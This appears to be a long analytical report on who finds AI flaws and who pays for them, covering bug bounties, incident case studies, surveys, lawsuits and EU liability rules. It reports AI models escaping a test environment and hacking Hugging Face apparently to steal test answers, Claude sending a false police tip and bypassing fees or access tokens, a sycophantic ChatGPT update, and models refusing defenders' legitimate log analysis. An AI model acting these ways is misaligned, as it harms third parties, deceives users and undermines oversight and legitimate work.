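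AI tools have made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them severe. If such tools cut the cost of the test in the worked example from $2 million to $200,000, a developer that bore more than 10% of the harm would run it.

When vulnerabilities become easier to search for, maintainers can end up spending more time checking reports. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after people sent in many false reports written with AI. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. If each report takes three hours to check, the checking time per real vulnerability rises from about 20 hours to about 60. As the tools improve, a larger share of reports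 will be correct, but maintainers will then have more flaws to repair.

Attackers can use the same tools. They can also compare a program before and after a patch to work out what the vendor fixed, which leaves customers less time to install it. In the disclosure deadline example, if attackers did four times as much harm while the flaw was secret, the best time for a patch would fall from 30 days to 15. The vendor would miss that deadline unless patching also became cheaper or lateness cost it more. AI can also help write patches, but customers still have to test and install them.

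### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI developers have adopted parts of this system, mostly for conventional security flaws. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind software security. They make three proposals:

- Researchers should follow shared rules of conduct and use a standard report that makes a flaw easier to reproduce and assess.
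- Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system should pass each report to every developer and deployer it might affect.

AI developers' bounty programmes cover a narrow range of problems. OpenAI raised its highest reward for security flaws to $100,000 in 2025. In March 2026 it added a programme for safety problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in an email take control of an AI agent. To qualify, the attack had to work at least half the time. Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 but excludes most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous questions. A user who notices occasional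 bad medical advice would not qualify for any of these rewards.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promise not to take legal action against people who research security flaws in good faith and follow their rules. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it doesn't protect researchers from a deployer or a public prosecutor. It is also of limited use if the company can still close a researcher's account for testing for an unlisted kind of flaw.

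An AI flaw can be harder to reproduce than a software bug, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A developer that tries a prompt 20 times will probably miss a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts. The result may also depend on the user's earlier messages, the deployer's hidden instructions or a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. A useful report therefore has to record these details and how often the failure happened. OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time saves its staff effort, but it excludes the rare failures that pre-release tests are most likely to miss.

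Fixes for AI models are also less certain than fixes for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the few lines of code that cause a bug and then confirm that the bug is gone. An AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly different prompt may still produce the failure. The developer can show that the failure has become rarer, but can seldom show that it won't happen again. Retraining or filtering can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

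When researchers should publish a flaw depends on how the developer released the model. Once the provider of a hosted model has fixed the flaw, publishing it puts few people at risk. With an open-weight model, publishing helps deployers protect themselves but also helps attackers who use old copies.

It may also be unclear who should fix the flaw. If an email tricks an AI agent into sending out private files, the model's developer could train it to ignore such instructions, the deployer could limit its access to files, and the email provider could filter the message. Each can reasonably say that another could fix the problem more cheaply. Some jailbreaks also work on several developers' models, so a researcher who reports one to a single company and then publishes it exposes the others. When conventional software has shared flaws, the CERT Coordination Center, funded largely by the US government,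 contacts the affected vendors. A similar centre for AI would need money from developers or taxpayers and a way to reach thousands of deployers.

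## Recorded AI failures and who paid for them

Nobody records AI flaws as systematically as software vulnerabilities, so most of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from company statements, official inquiries and the press. The table covers six well-documented cases. Robodebt involved no AI but is included because it is one of the most thoroughly investigated failures of automated decision-making. The last two cases happened while developers were testing or using their own models, so the victims were third parties.

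| Case | Known beforehand | Who found it, and when | Repair | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 (simple automation) | Government lawyers had advised that the method was unlawful | People with wrong debts complained early, but the scheme ran for about four years | The government cancelled the debts and refunded payments | Victims: A$751 million, later refunded, and distress. Taxpayers: A$587 million in agreed compensation |
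| Dutch childcare benefits, model used 2013–2020 (partly AI) | The tax authority knew that the model used nationality | Parents, a lawyer, journalists and politicians, over several years | The authority stopped using the model | Parents: repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Taxpayers: billions of euros |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, October 2023 | No public evidence that Cruise knew | Cruise, within a day | A software recall of 950 cars, five weeks later | Pedestrian: serious injuries. Cruise: a reported $8–12 million settlement, about $2.1 million in penalties, and its permits |
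| ChatGPT sycophancy update, April 2025 | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Users and OpenAI, within about three days | OpenAI went back to an older version after about five days | Users: unknown. OpenAI: unknown |
| False police tip, Philadelphia, July 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, within 81 days | Anthropic was changing its training in October | Police: staff time, amount unknown. Anthropic: unknown |
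| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI had seen warning signs | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face rebuilt machines, and OpenAI tightened its controls | Hugging Face: unknown. OpenAI: computing worth roughly $4–15 million, and slower research |

### Warnings before the harm

Under Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If it lacked more detailed earnings records, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would be treated as having earned A$500 a fortnight all year. The student would seem to have hidden income while on benefits and would get a demand for repayment.

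The system used arithmetic and no machine learning. Much of the harm came from removing the staff who used to check each case and from making people disprove their debts.

A royal commission found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had warned officials in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the law. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal doesn't publish decisions at that level, so few other people with similar debts could have known about the ruling.

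The government stopped averaging in November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025, a total of about A$1,350 per person. Taxpayers bear all of this. Compensation probably deters a government less than a company, because the officials who decide aren't spending their own money and the agency can't go out of business.

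From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims for officials to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials decided what to do with the claims, and they demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes. They also pursued some parents whom the model hadn't selected. A better model would have spared some families an investigation, but it wouldn't have changed the repayment rule.

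The Dutch state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but a fine that one public body pays to another mostly transfers taxpayers' money between them.

OpenAI had a much weaker warning before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025).

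OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released a sycophantic model update. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, even though its researchers had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

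Testing the update on a million users would probably have produced the same misleading result as a small trial. The arithmetic of rare failures applies only if testers can recognise a failure when they see one. Here the failure was common, but OpenAI relied on users' approval to detect it, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it thinks weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

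OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it hosts the model. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The harm to users from the sycophantic GPT‑4o update is unknown. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had encouraged one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would be 5,000 people, but nobody has measured the actual rate. OpenAI hasn't published what the mistake cost it either. It has since said that behaviour problems like this can block a release.

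### A rare failure on the road

The Cruise accident is closer to the one-in-a-million failure that ordinary testing misses. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misread the collision as an impact from the side. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

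Cruise, which General Motors owned, later estimated that without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million driverless miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%. Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to be 95% sure of seeing one.

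Engineers can also find such a flaw without driving more miles, by simulating a crash or staging it with a dummy, as long as somebody thinks of a pedestrian under the car. Developers can likewise test a chatbot for the failures they think of, but this is harder because a chatbot can fail in many more ways.

The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise vehicle reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement whose terms Cruise never disclosed. Cruise also paid $1.5 million to the US road safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case and $112,500 to a California regulator. These three penalties were for failing to tell the authorities fully about the dragging, not for the injury itself.

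Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more. California suspended them three weeks after the accident, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. The accident was only one reason, along with the business's losses and strong competition, so the whole $10 billion shouldn't be counted as a cost of the flaw.

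A company in this position can lose much more than the total value of the harm it caused. The threat of losing its permits gives it a reason to avoid flaws but also a reason to hide them, as does the threat of a falling share price after a recall. Fines as small as Cruise's probably don't outweigh the reason to hide flaws.

### Harm during testing

The worked example assumes that testing itself harms nobody. The Hugging Face incident shows that this isn't always true for AI models that can act on the internet.

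Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with several safeguards turned off. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

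This flaw was found before release, in the sense that one of the models was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to sell, but a third party still bore part of the cost.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff detected the intrusion and began containing it before they knew who was behind it. They rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside specialists. They also advised users to replace their access tokens, which took many people a little time. When staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models refused because the requests contained attack code, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own servers. The company hasn't said what all this cost.

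OpenAI used three million hours of processor time on its own investigation. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, with $7 million a reasonable guess. The computing may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case OpenAI lost the research it would otherwise have done. OpenAI also accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. A software vendor had to repair a previously unknown flaw that the models had exploited, and OpenAI had to notify the owners of four other services where its models had used people's accounts.

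Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's users build defences, so the figure isn't an estimate of the damage. OpenAI hadn't agreed by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A few days later Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI, but no payment has become public since.

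Delangue also said that Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees, lacked the legal resources or the will to sue (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Nobody disputes who caused this harm, and the victim is a well-known technology company. If Hugging Face doesn't sue, a small business that can't prove which model attacked it is much less likely to. Hugging Face also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the two companies work together and OpenAI has since given it special access to its security models.

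California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, asking a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices behind the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier private lawsuit, which OpenAI calls meritless.

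The false tip in Philadelphia did much less damage. On 18 July 2026, nine months after Anthropic began selling Claude Haiku 4.5, the company had the model invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

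Philadelphia police did not know about the AI agent's fake homicide tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then had to search their records for it, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. The police said that technology companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The direct harm was probably some lost staff time. It could have been much greater if a spam filter had not caught the tip, because detectives might have followed it up and raised a family's hopes.

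Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have. In some, it got around a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems right for the police tip but is hard to check for the others, since Anthropic left out the names of the organisations, partly at their own request. An organisation may ask for anonymity to protect itself from further attacks, but then nobody else can ask what the incident cost it.

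If the $2 million test in the worked example also carries a 5% chance of doing $20 million of damage to third parties, its expected cost to society rises to $3 million. The net gain falls from $2.7 million to $1.7 million, so testing is still worthwhile. Making the developer pay for the damage would encourage it to contain its tests better, but it would also make testing more expensive, which could deter some developers.

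### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

Case studies start from a failure, so they can't show how many similar systems worked well. Medical devices are one of the few areas where researchers can start from a full list of products, because companies need FDA authorisation to sell them and the FDA publishes recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, were recalled at least once, and there were 182 recall events in all, according to MedTech Dive. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, followed by a delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

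That 43% probably makes recalls look faster than they are, because many of these devices were new. A device authorised in early 2024 could be counted as recalled only if it was recalled early, since any later recall hadn't happened yet. For the same reason, 6.3% is probably too low as a forecast of how many of these devices companies will eventually recall. The study also includes a survival curve of the time each device went without a recall, which deals with this problem better because at each age it uses only the devices followed for that long.

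Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. That comparison is more informative than the statement by Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, to MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices hadn't been through clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the market by a route that seldom requires a trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference to the risk of recall.

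*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar link among 903 devices, though most of these were presumably in the earlier study too. Devices that people had used incorrectly also seemed to be recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of others. The plausible range ran from just under 1 to almost 11, so the true effect could be very large or nonexistent.

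Both studies support testing devices on patients before release, but neither proves that testing prevents recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways. A missing record of a study doesn't always mean there was no study. Popular devices might get more recalls just because more doctors can notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the first study's numbers. This may be partly because recalls are hard to count, since one fault can lead to several recall numbers and affect several devices.

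Recall counts also don't show who paid. The manufacturer normally pays for the correction, but hospitals may have to repeat scans and check old results, and a patient may never find out that a diagnosis was missed.

### Incident databases

For other kinds of AI, the closest thing to a public record is a set of databases built mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event into one numbered entry, and the numbers have passed 1,600. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD warns readers not to treat the contents as its official view.

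These databases are good for finding examples, but the number of reports about an incident is a poor guide to how much harm it did. The AI Incident Database has 16 reports about Claude Opus 4.7 breaking into one company's systems during a test. It has five about the exposure of more than 100,000 private chatbot conversations, and one about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors. A single dramatic event at a famous developer is easier to report than a small harm to each of many people, and a failure that no journalist hears about may get no entry.

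The number of incidents also depends on how each database divides events into entries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry about break-ins at three organisations, while the AI Incident Database has separate entries for at least two of Anthropic's incidents.

An even bigger problem is that databases rarely contain usage figures, because developers rarely publish them in enough detail. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents for a model that handles 100 million conversations a day, and five for a model that handles 10 million. The first model looks four times as dangerous, but the second has two and a half times as many incidents per conversation.

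Anthropic was an exception in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which the model had broken into real systems, or about one in 47,000, according to Fortune (2026). With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, even if the runs were independent. This rate applies only to hacking tests, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary users.

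That search missed a fourth incident, which a wider one later found, SecurityWeek reports. The first three dated from April to July, so some had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. They entered the databases only because a rival's announcement had led Anthropic to look.

### Surveys of company losses

Surveys can reach companies whose failures never made the news. In 2025 the consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Ninety-nine percent said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million, or about $4.3 billion across the group.

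Those numbers are much too broad to measure the cost of AI flaws. The most common problem was failing to comply with regulations, followed closely by setbacks to sustainability goals. A company whose chatbot worked perfectly but used too much electricity might count as having made a loss. The executives were also estimating from memory, and few companies keep separate accounts for AI mistakes.

The consulting firm McKinsey got a lower figure the same year by asking a different question. In its survey, 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported a problem with inaccurate output. McKinsey's sample included smaller organisations, which may explain some of the gap, since a mistake that costs a bank millions might go unnoticed in a firm with 20 employees.

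IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that 13% of the 600 organisations it covered had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. But IBM chose only organisations that had suffered some kind of data breach, so the figure doesn't measure the risk for companies in general.

EY and McKinsey sell advice about managing AI, and IBM sells security software, so all three benefit if readers conclude that AI losses are common and that companies need help. This doesn't make their figures wrong. The surveys cover only companies' own losses, not those of users and third parties, who may bear most of the harm. They also don't separate flaws that companies could have found before release from those they couldn't.

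### Why the records don't show how often flaws are found late

The cases are reasonably good evidence of how costs move from one party to another, because one well-documented example is enough to show that something can happen. A government can refund its victims years later with taxpayers' money, a company can lose more from a suspended permit than from a settlement, and a victim with a clear claim may decide not to sue.

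It is hard to tell from public records how often developers miss flaws before release, because a flaw fixed before release usually leaves no public trace. Suppose one developer's models have 100 serious flaws and it finds 95 before release, while another's have 20 and it finds 15. Each would have five flaws in an incident database, and the public record wouldn't show that the first developer missed 5% of its flaws and the second missed 25%.

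Settlements similarly distort the record of who paid. If ten people sue over a flaw, the developer may secretly settle the eight strongest cases for $1 million each and win the other two in court. A researcher who looked only at judgments would conclude that the developer paid nothing, when it paid $8 million. Researchers can also overestimate what a developer paid, because a large jury award makes news and often gets less attention when a judge later reduces it.

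The cases that become well known are also unusual. A royal commission with the power to demand documents investigated Robodebt, and Cruise paid a law firm to investigate and published the report. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe some of their own mistakes. The six cases leave out the cheaper or more embarrassing failures that companies keep quiet about, so averaging the six would show very little about a typical AI flaw. To calculate how often flaws are found late, a researcher would need each developer's count of the flaws it caught before release and a consistent definition of a flaw.

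## What court cases and compensation law show

Companies choose what to tell the public about their failures, but a court can order them to hand over test results, internal messages and chat logs. Lawsuits are therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a developer knew before release. They also determine who pays, but slowly, and most AI lawsuits are still at an early stage.

To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In a product liability case, the person has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. AI companies have contested nearly all of these points.

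Court documents differ in how much they establish. A complaint contains only allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the law would allow the claim if the allegations were true. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on who was right.

| Case | Outcome by December 2026 | Time since the harm | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Tribunal decision on the evidence, February 2024 | 15 months | Air Canada: C$812 |
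| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Ruling that most claims could go ahead, May 2025, then a settlement, January 2026 | 22 months to the settlement | Amounts and shares are secret |
| Los Angeles social media trial | Jury verdict, March 2026 | Several years (the case began in 2023) | Meta and YouTube, unless a higher court overturns the verdict |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Allegations and denials, no verdict | 20 months so far | Nobody yet |

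### A deployer answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

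The case was unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and could show exactly how much it had cost. Nobody needed to find out why the chatbot had made the mistake, and whoever developed it wasn't a party to the case. A deployer in Air Canada's position would have to recover the money from its supplier under their contract, which probably caps the amount.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and awards like this do little to deter mistakes unless many customers claim. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers, costing each C$650, and only one took the airline to a tribunal, the airline would bear about 0.1% of the harm.

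### Whether an AI app is a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued both the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, alleging that her son had become addicted to the app, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Her strict product liability claims depended on whether the app was a product or a service.

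In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for some purposes. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which allowed claims about defects in the app itself but not about ideas or expressions within it. For example, a missing age check would be a defect in the app, while a cruel remark by one of its characters might count as expression. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

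The companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Other victims can still cite the ruling, though courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

A similar distinction helped the plaintiff in the Los Angeles social media trial. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In November 2025 the judge rejected that defence and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their services negligently and had failed to warn of the danger. Under this reasoning, a company can be liable for features such as endless scrolling even if it isn't liable for the videos users post.

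The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the words. That probably also weakens any defence based on Section 230. If developers train a model to be agreeable and it then agrees with a user's delusion, the harmful sentence results directly from the design. One jury's verdict doesn't settle this for other courts, and a higher court could reject the reasoning.

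OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product when it asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Even if that argument succeeded, victims could still sue for negligence.

### Claims about testing before release

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI did the wrong kind of safety testing as well as too little of it. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a statement acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

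Single-prompt tests can miss a lot even if safeguards don't weaken during a conversation. A safeguard that fails on one message in 1,000 would score 99.9%, but someone who sent 300 messages about a dangerous subject in a day would have a 26% chance of getting at least one failure. The chance is higher if the safeguard does weaken.

If the allegation is true, a court could find the omission careless, because testing long conversations was possible in 2024. But the family would also have to show that better testing would have prevented the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it and says that the chatbot directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

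The Raine case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of these suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None of the 33 had reached a verdict.

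Coordination lets one judge decide questions that the cases share, and lets families split the cost of obtaining documents and hiring experts. It can also delay an individual family's case while the court deals with issues that matter more to others.

Newer cases involve other kinds of harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. A claim like this may be easier to prove than one about suicide, because doctors can say whether the schedule was dangerous and a chat log can show where it came from.

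### Third parties and the evidence they need

Some of the people suing never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). A separate case on the son's side is in federal court, which refused to delay it for the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

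Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, so these cases depend heavily on what the company could have foreseen. In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument is harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but hadn't told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If OpenAI had never monitored the account, the families would have had less evidence that it knew of the danger. This is another way liability can discourage a company from looking for problems.

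The developer usually holds the evidence. Third parties can't see the attacker's conversations, and a dead user's family may not have the password. The father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese teenager whose family is suing OpenAI, said investigators examined his son's devices but gave the family no information for three months.

A court order can speed up access to a company's records. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to hand his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That case was an emergency, whereas disputes over thousands of internal documents about training and testing take far longer.

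Victims have some bargaining power before trial because they can demand documents. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that companies may face broad demands for internal test results and pressure to settle even in cases they would eventually win. A settlement can therefore reflect the cost of the lawsuit, or fear of an unpredictable jury, as much as the strength of the evidence.

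Delay also affects what the company does in the meantime. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks to save itself. Suppose a company worth $5 billion expects to lose all of it in court in two years. A rushed release with a 20% chance of earning $10 billion would appeal to its owners, even if it would probably cause more damage, because they already expect to lose their stake.

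### Lawsuits that don't compensate victims directly

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

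State consumer protection laws usually let an attorney general win by proving that a company misled the public, without having to show that the deception caused a particular injury, which is the hardest part of most victims' cases. But the state may keep much of the money it recovers, and a company can reduce its liability under these laws by promising less about safety instead of testing more.

In November, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court to order changes rather than award damages. If it succeeds, future victims will benefit, but the organisations already attacked will still bear their own costs.

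### The new EU rules

The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software and other products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It settles several questions that American courts are still deciding. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and contracts can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

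A victim still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an app in February 2027 that uses AI to calculate her insulin doses. In May the developer releases an update that occasionally doubles the dose, and she ends up in hospital.

1. **Loss.** She can claim for physical injury, including €12,000 for care and €3,000 in lost earnings. If national law compensates pain and suffering, she might receive another €10,000, for a total of €25,000.
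2. **Defect.** The developer can't escape by showing that the app was safe when she bought it, because the defect came from an update under its control. Failing to supply a necessary safety update can also make a product defective.
3. **Evidence.** Her dose history and hospital records make the claim plausible, so the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the update. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
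4. **Cause.** Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. The developer can rebut this, for example by showing that she never took the dose the app recommended.
5. **Who pays.** If the error came from another company's model built into the app, she can probably claim the full amount from either company. They then divide the cost between themselves.

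The court can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that injury. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This could matter a lot for AI, since even a model's developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

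Now suppose the same woman uses an AI tax app, and an update makes it misread a rule. She underpays her tax and owes €25,000 in penalties. The loss is just as large and the mistake just as easy to trace, but she recovers nothing under the directive because she lost only money. She would have to rely on her contract with the app's maker or on national negligence law, which often doesn't compensate pure financial loss either.

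The directive covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. If the tax app had deleted her family photographs, she could have claimed the cost of restoring them. Only individuals can claim, so a company couldn't do so if an AI agent deleted its business records.

It is less clear how the directive applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though one of its columns wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Information isn't a product under the new directive either. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like a newspaper column or a faulty calculation by a dosing app.

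The new rules will also take time to have an effect. A system already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software, until someone substantially modifies the system. A major new version of a model would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small correction might not.

### Flaws that nobody could have found

The development-risk defence could matter most for flaws that testing missed. Under the directive, the manufacturer has to prove that the defect could not have been discovered, either when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, so the manufacturer can't rely on its own staff's ignorance.

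The developer of a hosted model still controls it after release. If researchers publish a way to detect a flaw six months after release, the developer can't keep relying on the earlier state of knowledge. A developer that has stopped issuing updates to an open-weight model has a better chance of using the defence.

An English case under the 1985 rules suggests that the defence may be narrow. In 2001 a court considered claims by 114 people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. The suppliers could not tell which bags were infected but knew that some were, so the court rejected the defence.

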